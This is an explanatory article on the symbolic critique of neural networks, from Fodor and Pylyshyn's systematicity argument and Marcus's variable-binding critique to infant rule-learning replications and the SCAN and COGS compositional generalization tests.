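# The symbolic-manipulation critique of deep learning and its track record

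## What do symbolic critics say neural networks lack?

The symbolic critique of deep learning is the argument that artificial neural networks lack variables, rules and structured representations, and cannot reach general intelligence without them. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It produced today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers, but the critique began in the 1980s, when cognitive scientists disagreed over whether networks could explain the human mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published its classic statement in 1988. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus split the critique into separate claims about variables, structure and individuals, and he has since applied it to successive generations of AI systems.

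### How a neural network computes and learns

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In the simplest case, this function is a threshold that sets the activation to 1 (on) if the sum is at least 1 and to 0 (off) otherwise. A threshold unit with two inputs computes the logical function OR if both weights are 1.0, because one active input is enough to turn it on, and AND if both weights are 0.5, because both inputs must be active.

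*Multilayer Perceptrons* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of the same book in its 2003 printing, describes a function that this small network cannot compute. "Exclusive or" is true when exactly one of the two inputs is on, and no pair of weights will produce it. Adding a layer of hidden units between input and output solves the problem. One hidden unit computes AND, another computes OR, and the output unit receives the OR with weight 1.0 and the AND with weight −1.0, so the two signals cancel when both inputs are on. Layered networks of this kind, called multilayer perceptrons, were the main target of Marcus's book.

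Programmers do not normally choose the weights. Training starts from random ones and compares the network's output with a target, example by example. For a connection from an input unit to an output unit, the basic learning rule is:

change in weight = η × (target − observed output) × activation of the input unit

Here η, the learning rate, is a small constant. If the output was too low, the weights from active inputs rise a little, and the weights from inputs at zero do not change. Hidden units have no targets, so back-propagation works backwards from the output to estimate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams introduced this method in 1986. The procedure is a form of gradient descent. If the error is pictured as height on hilly ground, with the weights as coordinates, each adjustment is a short step downhill.

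A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Jeffrey Elman built a small early version around 1990, with a vocabulary of 23 words. He trained it on sentences generated by an artificial grammar. Extra units gave it a sort of memory by feeding a copy of the hidden layer's previous state back into that layer. After training, the network could often predict plausible continuations even for strings as complex as "boys who chase dogs see girls", though Elman had given it no grammatical rules. Some philosophers and psychologists took this as a sign that the mind might do without such rules too.

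Current models keep Elman's task but change most of the rest. They train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and use the transformer, a network design from 2017 built around a mechanism called attention. At each position in a text, attention computes how much weight to give other positions and draws in information from them accordingly, so a name from several sentences back can be as available as the previous word. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) liken this to how a conventional computer addresses its memory. Fetching whatever is stored in a given place is also a good part of symbol manipulation.

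### Variables, rules and a family tree

A symbol is a discrete token that stands for something and that a system processes according to its form. A variable is a placeholder that can take any value of its kind, like x in school algebra. In this debate, a rule is a relation between variables that holds for every value they can take, such as y = x + 2. Variable binding links a variable to its current value, and a system with several variables must also keep track of which value belongs to which variable. Marcus (2020) observes in *The Next Decade in AI* that practically all the world's software relies on these mechanisms. A programmer defines an operation once and, bugs aside, it works on inputs that nobody has tried.

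People seem to do something similar with kinship. Someone who knows the rule "if x is a sibling of y, then y is a sibling of x" and learns that Dweezil is Moon's sibling can immediately conclude that Moon is Dweezil's, even if they had never heard of either one. The rule mentions neither of them, but it can be applied by binding x to Dweezil and y to Moon. A memorised list of sibling pairs would not help, because this pair is not on it.

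Hinton had trained a network on this sort of material in 1986. The network had a separate input unit for each of 24 people in two family trees and each of 12 relationships. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts about them and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another, and some hidden units came to track a person's generation and branch of the family, which the input did not state. The network did generalize, but only among people already in the training data. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, objects that Hinton never tested a case like Dweezil and Moon, and that the network would fail it because a new person needs a new input unit, and nothing the network has learned about the old units carries over to the new one.

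The objection is sound for that network, but only because the network gives each person a separate unit. A language model can spell an unfamiliar name from fragments that occur in thousands of other words, so whether it handles Dweezil has to be tested.

The other idea central to the dispute is compositionality, which means that an expression's meaning depends on its parts and on how they combine. "The book on the table" and "the table on the book" use the same words but differ in meaning because the words are combined differently. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) illustrates what compositionality requires of a mechanism by comparing two imagined machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape, however long or strange P is. It can do this because "A and B" contains "A"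 as a literal part, which the machine can operate on. The network has one unit that the experimenter has labelled "A and B", another labelled "A", and a connection from the first to the second. The labels have no effect on how the network runs, and the unit labelled "A and B" does not contain the unit labelled "A". The network therefore needs a further connection to infer C from "C and D".

### The three claims

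Marcus's book proposes three hypotheses about the mind: that it represents relations between variables, that it has recursively structured representations (structures that can contain others of the same sort), and that it represents individuals separately from kinds. The critique claims that neural networks lack all three capacities because they have no variables, no representations built from parts, and no separate records for individuals. Marcus (2003) insists in *Cognitive Architecture*, the book's opening chapter, that each hypothesis could be true or false independently of the others. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) still use the same three components as a starting specification in *How to Build Marcus’s Algebraic Mind*.

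"No variables" is shorthand, and Marcus warns against saying flatly that multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of weight 1.0 copies any number it receives, and it can learn that rule from a handful of examples. It cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as which telephone number belongs to which name in a directory. Networks that spread a variable over many units can, and some settings of their weights do amount to a rule, but back-propagation does not favor those settings. The claim is therefore that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a rule, which leaves open whether a different design or learning method would do better.

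The claim about structure comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of two machines. Their best-known argument, from systematicity, rests on the same claim. They argue that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Marcus's claim is again narrower. He argues that the coding schemes in common use could not distinguish "the book on the table" from "the table on the book", and then proposes a way neural hardware might.

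The later debate pays the least attention to how networks represent individuals. In the networks of the 1990s, input units usually stood for properties or categories, such as furry, four-legged or cat. Two cats with the same properties, Felix and Morris, therefore produce the same pattern of activation, and so does the pair of them together. Marcus compared this with an experiment by Cristina Sorrentino, who showed three-year-olds a toy bear in a colourful bib and told them, "This is Zavy." She then moved the bear, took off its bib, put an identical bear in the old spot and dressed that one in the bib. When she asked which was Zavy, the children pointed to the first bear, as adults do. A multilayer perceptron that Marcus trained on the task associated the name more strongly with the decoy, because it had linked the name to a set of features that the decoy now had. A database avoids this mistake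 by keeping one record per individual and updating it when that individual's location or clothing changes.

These criticisms don't rule out symbol manipulation in a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a network can implement a symbolic system, and Marcus writes that he does "not argue that no form of connectionism can succeed". Connectionism is the programme of explaining or building minds with neural networks. Implementational connectionism treats networks as the hardware on which symbol manipulation runs. The critics attack eliminative connectionism, which holds that networks explain thought without any symbol manipulation.

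### The main critics and defenders

Fodor had argued since the 1970s that thinking takes place in a "language of thought" with its own grammar. Pylyshyn shared that view and also studied how people track several moving objects at once. Steven Pinker, a psychologist of language, separated questions about minds from questions about machines more clearly than the other critics. In 1988, he and the linguist Alan Prince attacked a network that formed English past tenses without an explicit rule, and they distinguished implementational from eliminative connectionism. Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, took the argument from child language into AI. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has worked with Marcus on common-sense questions that expose language models' mistakes.

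Among the critics' opponents, Hinton has been the most scornful. In 2015 he compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once wrongly thought light needed to travel through. Yet in a 1988 paper with David Touretzky, which Marcus quotes, he accepted that people need explicit rules for deliberate reasoning, such as applying "i before e except after c". Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that an object stays the same object wherever it appears in an image. Yoshua Bengio concedes that current methods generalize poorly beyond their training data, but looks for a solution mainly within deep learning.

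Paul Smolensky is harder to classify because he championed neural networks but also devised a way for them to bind variables, the tensor product. Suppose the pattern 110 stands for John and 011 for the role of agent, the one who acts. Multiplying every entry of one pattern by every entry of the other gives a three-by-three grid of numbers that encodes "John is the agent" without a unit reserved for that fact. Marcus accepts this as a form of binding but adds that a network would need further mechanisms to apply rules to the result.

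### A thesis about minds and a thesis about machines

Much of the argument conflates two claims, that the human mind is not a network of the kind the critics describe and that such networks cannot reach general intelligence. Pinker separated them in a June 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It is a question for cognitive science whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and a question for engineering whether scaling up such models is the way to better AI. A network could match or outdo people while working differently, just as an aeroplane can match or outdo a bird.

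Pinker notes that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of text, equivalent to some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. This is good evidence that children learn in some other way, but poor evidence that GPT-3's successors would stall, because a company can collect far more text than any child will ever hear. A model that cannot understand language cannot be a correct theory of how people understand it, but even a model that performs perfectly might work quite unlike a person.

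Fodor and Pylyshyn defended only the thesis about minds, and Marcus's 2001 book is also mostly about minds. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) explicitly states the thesis about machines. It lists ten limits of deep learning and concludes that AI will also need other techniques to reach general intelligence. In 2020 Marcus went further and wrote that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", GPT-3's error-prone predecessor.

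Applying an argument about human minds to machines requires an extra premise. Marcus argues that symbol manipulation is the only known machinery that handles abstract knowledge reliably, so a robust AI will have to include it. This was defensible as a description of engineering in 2020, but it is much weaker as a forecast because, as Marcus grants in an earlier book, he cannot rule out alternatives nobody has yet proposed.

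Pinker doubts machines for a different reason, which is that he considers "general intelligence" a meaningless notion because intelligence always serves particular goals in a particular environment. He therefore thinks the question of whether scaling will reach it is badly posed. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, replies that a simulated Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original would clearly count as superintelligent under any definition. That would leave only the engineering question, on which Aaronson expected far more evidence by the end of the decade.

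Recently, Griffiths and colleagues have also used neural networks to draw conclusions about human minds. They argue that because modern networks combine ideas and produce novel sentences much as people do, these abilities no longer show that human minds use symbols in ways that networks do not. The group includes Brenden Lake, whose earlier experiments Marcus had cited against networks. They still give symbols a role. The networks learned from language and computer code, which are products of symbolic systems, and the group thinks logic and grammar still describe the problems that a mind has to solve.

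Marcus has drawn nearly the opposite lesson from recent progress. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and kept compact symbolic notes on the state of each puzzle as it worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and its use of symbolic world models "extraordinarily" vindicating, but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

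## Why were networks expected to fail beyond their training data?

Critics had two main reasons to expect neural networks to fail on unfamiliar cases. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could have a certain property of human thought only by chance or by implementing a symbol system. In 1998, Marcus argued that the equations that adjust a network's weights tie what it learns to the inputs it was trained on. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is better known, but Marcus's yields predictions that anyone can check with a small simulation.

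### The argument from systematicity

Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they can learn any entry without the others. People do learn words independently like this, and plenty of them know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer". But Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the ability to produce sentences is systematic, in that no native speaker can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic too.

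Fodor and Pylyshyn could instead have argued from the infinite range of language. Linguists had long held that people can in principle understand sentences of any length, and that a finite mind can do this only by combining parts. But Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland denied that people have this unlimited ability, and noted how quickly readers get lost in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this a poor objection, since nobody gets lost in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", but they still preferred to argue from systematicity because it doesn't require assuming that the ability is unlimited.

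The argument has four steps:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. Symbol systems explain why. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same parts and follow the same rule, so a system that can form one can form the other.
3. A network without structured representations might happen to be systematic, but its design gives no reason to expect this.
4. The mind therefore has structured representations, and a neural network can at most be the hardware that implements them.

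The third step is easiest to see in Hinton's proposed scheme, which has one feature for "John as agent" and another for "the girl as patient" (the one acted upon). Fodor and Pylyshyn object that these features have no internal parts, so "John as agent" is no more closely related to "John as patient" than to "has a handle". A network could easily have either of the John features without the other.

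### How well the premises hold up

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody could plausibly deny the first premise for language, and they were willing to bet that it holds for animals too. If it did not, some animals should be able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They admitted exceptions. Idioms such as "kicked the bucket" do not get their meaning from their parts, and some animals may recognise a predator's outline as an unanalysed whole.

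In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues argue that the exceptions go much further. Given the rule "You can only drink if you are over 21", people easily work out whose age to check in a bar. They do dramatically worse when the same logical problem is put in abstract terms, although a mind that reasoned purely by form should do equally well on both. The usual defence is that people have a systematic competence but limits on memory or attention sometimes keep them from showing it. O'Reilly and colleagues reply that commercial symbolic programs have few such limits and still struggle with common sense. That is evidence that symbols are not enough for intelligence, but not evidence against people having an underlying systematic competence.

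None of their examples is a person who can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. They also concede that people can judge the grammar of nonsense sentences and learn algebra, and that the networks of the 1980s did not satisfactorily explain these abilities. The first premise therefore survives in a weaker form, which is that people are systematic about who did what to whom but much less so in how they reason.

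The second premise has a gap, because symbol systems, like networks, allow systematicity but don't guarantee it without a further assumption. Fodor and Pylyshyn derive systematicity from a rule that allows any noun phrase on either side of a verb like "loves". But a programmer could write an equally symbolic grammar with separate classes of noun phrases for subjects and objects, and put "John" only in the subject class. This grammar would accept "John loves the girl" and reject "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects so differently. That is evidence about which grammar children have, but it doesn't show that they have this grammar because they have symbols.

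Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would need more support. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, calls the step from systematicity to a symbolic mind an invalid inference to the best explanation. Such an inference accepts a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals, so its strength depends on which rivals were considered. Fodor and Pylyshyn say in passing that no other explanation seems to be available, but they were writing in 1988, when connectionism had been fashionable for only two or three years. Antony also thinks they beg the question by assuming that symbolic and connectionist accounts exclude each other, but agrees that they set connectionists an important empirical challenge.

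Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that networks are a theory of implementation but reject the last step, that implementation does not matter to psychology. They also say that Fodor and Pylyshyn misdescribed connectionism, since several researchers had already tried to represent structure in networks. One method of adding two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and add it to the first. It always gets the right answer, but it needs a million steps to add a million to a million, a sum most people can do in less than a second. Connectionists had estimated that the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row in one second. Chater and Oaksford note that even if the true limit is a hundred times higher, the brain would be too slow to use this method. A psychologist who ignored the brain's hardware could not tell that this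 was the wrong theory of how people add.

### Binding John and Mary to their roles

Smolensky's tensor product was one answer to the challenge. To represent a sentence like "John loves Mary", a network needs two bindings at once, one for each person, and Smolensky's method adds them together.

For a small example, let John be the pattern (1, 1, 0) and Mary (0, 1, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved be (1, −1). Multiplying each entry for a person by each entry for a role gives a grid with three rows and two columns. The network adds the grid for the lover to the grid for the loved:

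| Row | John as lover | Mary as loved | Sum: "John loves Mary" | Sum: "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two sentences get different grids, even though the same six units represent both and no unit stands for "John as lover". Adding the patterns for John and Mary without roles would have given (1, 2, 1) for both sentences.

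The network can also recover the parts. To find the lover, it multiplies each row by the lover pattern (1, 1), adds the two products and halves the result. For "John loves Mary", the three rows give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which is the pattern for John. The same calculation on the other grid gives 0, 1, 1, the pattern for Mary. This works because the two role patterns are at right angles, so the pattern for the person loved cancels out.

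Tensor products also require few units. In an example from Marcus, a network has to bind any of 128 individuals to any of four roles. With a separate unit for every combination, it needs 512 units. With tensor products, it needs 23: seven for the individual, two for the role and 14 for the product. That count is slightly too low if the network must hold all four bindings at once, because the four roles then need at least four units to stay separable, but this raises the total only to 39. Marcus nevertheless doubts that the mind stores deeply nested structures this way.

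Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in 1990. They argued that the word "John" is physically present whenever a written or spoken sentence containing it is, so it can influence what happens next. In a tensor product, the pattern for "John" is not physically present and can only be calculated from the numbers. They also argued that an explanation of systematicity has to show that it follows from the network's design, not just that a network can be systematic. Nothing about tensor products forces a network that can represent "John loves Mary" to represent "Mary loves John".

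The complaint about missing parts is weaker than it sounds. John's pattern doesn't appear in the grid as a separate item, but other units can recover it with a fixed multiplication, so it can still affect later processing. The demand for a guarantee is fair, but the symbolic grammar with separate classes for subjects and objects doesn't provide one either.

Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists five network models that their designers or others said met the challenge, and adds that no major supporter of the symbolic view had conceded in print that any of them did. One reason is that the challenge was to achieve systematicity without "merely implementing" a symbol system, and critics could say that any network that succeeded by binding fillers to roles had implemented one.

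### The past tense and the identity function

The dispute over the English past tense had more data. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a two-layer network to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense, hoping to show that children could learn both "walked" and "sang" without an explicit rule. Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 that the network had no variable for "any verb, whatever it sounds like". In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) reports that when Sandeep Prasada and Pinker gave the network verbs unlike those it was trained on, it produced "imin" as the past tense of "smeeb" and "bro" as the past tense of "ploanth", where an English speaker would just add "-ed". Sound alone also doesn't determine a verb's past tense. Three-year-olds who have watched someone "ringing" their finger, by putting a ring on it, say that the person "ringed" it, so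 the same sound has two past tenses, "ringed" and "rang". People also don't prefer the regular ending simply because it is common. The German plural "-s" applies to fewer than 10 percent of nouns, yet German speakers use it for unusual cases much as English speakers use "-ed". Pinker and his allies concluded that people apply a rule to regular verbs and keep the irregular ones in an associative memory, which might itself be a network. Connectionists kept building alternatives, and Marcus counted at least 21 models of inflection, a few of which openly implemented both the rule and the memory.

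Marcus wanted a simple case that would show why such failures happen. A learner is trained on four strings, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself as the output. When then given 1111, people answer 1111, because they take the rule to be "copy the input". A network trained by back-propagation generally outputs 1110.

The basic learning rule, which multiplies the learning rate, the error and the input's activation, explains this. Take the simplest possible network, in which each input digit connects directly to each output digit, and look at the output for the fourth digit. Suppose that the weights into it from the four inputs start at 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and that the learning rate is 0.1. The training item 1110 produces an output of 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The target is 0, so the error is −0.5. The updates are:

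- each of the first three weights: 0.1 × (−0.5) × 1 = −0.05
- the fourth weight: 0.1 × (−0.5) × 0 = 0

All the training numbers are even, so the fourth input is always 0 and the fourth weight stays at its random starting value of 0.3. Training adjusts the other three weights until together they add nothing to the fourth output on inputs such as 1110. Given 1111, the network therefore produces a fourth output of about 0.3, which is below the threshold of 1 and becomes 0. Training on more even numbers would not help, because the change to the fourth weight is multiplied by the fourth input, which would still be 0.

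Marcus calls this input independence. A second property, output independence, causes problems even when every input has been active. The error for the fourth output depends only on that output's target and activation, so learning to copy the first three digits does not train the weights that feed the fourth. Hidden layers can give the outputs better features, but the network must still learn separately how each output should use them.

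In the full simulation, Marcus trained a network with ten hidden units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network learned the task when it trained on all 1,024 possible inputs. When it trained only on the even numbers and was then given ten 1s, it output nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of layers made no difference.

People come to the task knowing what digits are, while the network does not. To address this difference, Marcus first trained the network to copy all ten digits, so that the last input and output were well trained, and then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still did not extend reversal to odd numbers, so experience with a digit in one task did not carry over to the other.

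The same problem affects words. Marcus trained a network like Elman's, with one unit per word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When he then gave it "a blicket is a", the network did not predict "blicket". By the same reasoning, a network that had learned the pattern for 999 words would fail on the thousandth.

Elman suggested that networks could avoid this by giving each word a pattern spread over shared units. But the output can then be ambiguous when the network has to predict several possible next words at once. Suppose four words have the patterns 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101. Activating the first and last together gives 1111, and so does activating the middle two, so the output does not show which pair the network predicted. Elman had tried random patterns over shared units for the outputs in 1988, and reported that the network still made many mistakes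 after five passes through 10,000 sentences.

These results let Marcus specify where he expected networks to fail. He defined a network's training space by the values that each input feature takes during training. In the four-digit example, 0110 lies inside the training space because each of its digits appeared in the same position during training, even though the whole number did not. The number 1111 lies outside because the last digit was never 1. Networks may or may not generalize inside the space, but Marcus claims that back-propagation cannot extend a rule such as copying outside it. New combinations of familiar parts can fall inside the space, and his proof does not predict failure on those that do.

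The network's answer is mathematically valid, since it continued a pattern that held in every example it saw, where the last digit of the output was 0. Marcus acknowledges this, and adds that generalizing narrowly might suit some kinds of learning, such as motor skills, where people do it too. His objection is that people can also generalize more broadly.

The proof applies only to networks that learn separate weights for each input and output. It does not cover a network that uses the same weights at every position, because training on the first digit changes the weights that also handle the fourth. Transformers share weights across positions, though that alone does not mean they will learn to copy. Marcus expected that a network not covered by the proof would turn out to implement operations over variables.

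### Seven-month-olds and made-up syllables

The argument depends on people generalizing where networks do not, and in 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants can do this. For two minutes, the infants heard three-syllable "sentences" with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". They then heard sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a loudspeaker beside a flashing light. An infant who had learned only which syllables tend to follow which could not have told the two patterns apart, because none of the test syllables had occurred before. The researchers measured how long each infant looked at the light, assuming that infants attend longer to a pattern that surprises them.

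In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the pattern changed. The second experiment prevented them from relying on sequences of particular speech sounds, and again 15 of 16 looked longer. The third compared AAB with ABB, so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants told them apart. The effects were large, ranging from 0.76 to 1.19 standard deviations.

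Connectionists replied with at least nine models in less than a year. Marcus argued that the ones that worked contained variables somewhere. Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained a network with an external teacher that applied the rule "if x = y, output 1, otherwise 0". Thomas Shultz represented each position in the sentence with one unit, whose activation encoded the syllable there, so that a single weight could copy any syllable. Michael Gasser and Eliana Colunga gave their network units that directly measure how similar two syllables are.

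The best reply builds on this last idea. If infants automatically hear whether a syllable is the same as an earlier one, ABB becomes "different, same", and ordinary statistical learning over "same" and "different" is enough to learn the pattern. The comparison has to work for any two syllables, and Marcus counts that as an operation over variables. But it is much more limited than a general ability to learn and apply rules, and the experiment could not show which of the two the infants used.

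Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes came closest to doing without such an operation. Their network had an extra hidden layer and some weights that were frozen during testing, and it learned new sentences faster if they followed the old pattern. But its responses depended on which syllable came last. After practice on "wo fe wo", it favoured "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe", which has the practised pattern, because "wo" was a familiar ending. Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao tested infants on the same material and reported that the infants relied on the pattern.

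All these models may have been explaining an effect that is much smaller than it looked, or absent. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, a meta-analysis of 91 studies by Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues, found an average effect of only 0.25 standard deviations. It still gave Marcus some support, because infants learned patterns with adjacent repetitions about as well as patterns without them, which counts against the idea that they merely detect doubled syllables. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) then closely repeated the original experiment at several centres and reported in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* that infants looked equally long at both kinds of sentence. FORRT's *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed.

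In September 2026, the largest test, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), reported no sign of rule learning in infants aged five to 12 months. It tested 839 infants in 30 laboratories and analysed the data of 650. The data were about 30 times more likely if the infants had no preference than if they had one, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no significant effect. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention made no difference. The study was not an exact copy of the original, because it used new recordings with sounds that occur in many languages. The 19 infants most like the original ones, seven-month-olds learning English and tested with the original method, also showed no effect, though so small a group could easily miss a modest one.

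Looking times are an indirect measure, and infants might learn a pattern without preferring to hear it broken. Still, Visser and colleagues tested enough infants to detect an effect a tenth the size of the original ones, so the 1999 experiment is now weak evidence that babies manipulate variables. This weakens the argument about back-propagation less, because that argument only requires that someone can see a few even numbers copied and then copy 1111 correctly, which adults do easily.

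## Can networks recombine known parts in new ways?

Marcus's simulations used tiny networks, but by 2017 much larger ones were translating everyday text between languages. These networks had to generalize in some way, because most of the sentences people gave them were new. Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni devised a test called SCAN to find out whether the networks recombined words by rule or only handled sentences similar to their training data.

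### Learning to jump twice

SCAN is a miniature language of commands. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) generated SCAN's 20,910 commands from 13 words and paired each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks. "Jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times.

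They tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, as Elman's did, and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 designs and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

- **Random split:** The networks trained on 80% of the commands and took the test on the rest. The best design got 99.8% right.
- **Length split:** The networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best design got 20.8% right.
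- **"Jump" split:** The networks saw "jump" only by itself, but saw the other verbs in every combination. The test consisted of commands such as "jump twice". The best design got 1.2% right.

The random split is easy because its test commands consist of familiar pieces. For example, the training set contained each half of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" 83 times in other commands.

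According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test commands in the length split contain a phrase like "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and so never occurs in training. This explains the low score, but a network that could recombine known parts should still have handled these phrases, since "around", "left" and "thrice" all appeared in training in other combinations. Part of the problem was that the networks ended their answers too early. When Lake and Baroni prevented this in the best network, its score rose to 60.2%.

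The "jump" split comes closest to the argument from systematicity. Lake and Baroni ran the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump", and the best network scored 90.3%. Turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce that action in combination with others, but they had been trained to jump only for the bare command "jump". Adding eight combined commands with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could learn to combine a new verb, but only gradually and from many examples, whereas a rule for "twice" would have applied to any verb at once.

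A learner who has only heard "jump" alone might reasonably conclude that it doesn't combine with other words. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) describes a fairer test. The training set includes "around left" and plenty of evidence that "left" and "right" work alike, but never "around right". Recurrent networks got 2.5% of the "around right" commands correct. Better tuning had raised their score on the "jump" split, but only to 12.5%.

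A convolutional network, which does not read word by word, did much better, scoring 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right". Baroni and Roberto Dessì first guessed that it had learned some of the rules, perhaps the one for "twice" but not the one for "thrice". Its mistakes did not fit this guess. It carried out "run around right" correctly but not "walk around right". It also carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but not "jump left after run", a mistake it would not have made if it had learned what "after" means.

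### Practice with invented languages

Lake and Baroni later changed the training instead of the network. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, took a small standard transformer and applied a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training a system on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning. The method works as follows:

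1. A program invents a language with four words for colours and three words for operations, such as repeating a colour three times.
2. The network receives 14 study examples, which pair phrases in the language with rows of coloured circles, and a new phrase to translate.
3. The network answers, and back-propagation adjusts its weights.
4. The program switches to another language, in which the same words mean different things. Training covers 100,000 of these languages.
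5. For the test, the weights stay fixed. The network gets study examples from a language that was not in its training set and translates new phrases.

Memorising a word's meaning is useless here, because the meaning soon changes. The network can only improve by getting better at working out meanings from the examples and combining them.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of test to 25 people. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. The participants studied 14 examples, then translated ten new phrases. They got 80.7% exactly right, and the network got 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%.

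The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the network's training answers, at about the rate people make them. A more informative result is that their most systematic network got everything right when it gave its best answer each time instead of sampling from several. The human score is also informative, because earlier arguments had mostly relied on thought experiments about what people can do.

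The same method nearly solved the parts of SCAN that involve new combinations of words. With word meanings reshuffled during training, the error rate was at most 0.22% on "jump", "around right" and a similar "opposite right" split. With ordinary training, the same transformer got 99.3% of the "jump" commands wrong.

The network did not handle new sentence structures, however. It failed every item in SCAN's length split and every item with a new structure in COGS, a 2020 test that requires translating English sentences into logical formulas. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that in COGS's first year, transformers scored 96 to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence but only 16 to 35% on new ones. Lake and Baroni's ordinary transformer later closed much of that gap without any special method, getting about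 94% of the cases with new words right. But those cases are easier than the ones with new structures, and they make up most of the test. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 18 categories in COGS that put new words into known structures and only three that require new structures. A successor called SLOG adds 17 categories that require new structures.

### How far the practice carries

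Critics of the 2023 result argue that the network learned a narrow family of tasks rather than a general skill. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network with the 100,000 in the training set. They found that 179 of the 200 combined their operations in a way that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word stands for which colour or operation. This overlap does not undermine the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had kept the language used for that comparison out of training, even in relabelled form. But Woydt and colleagues also found languages on which a network did badly. In the worst case it got 41% right, partly because it confused the words for "twice" and "thrice".

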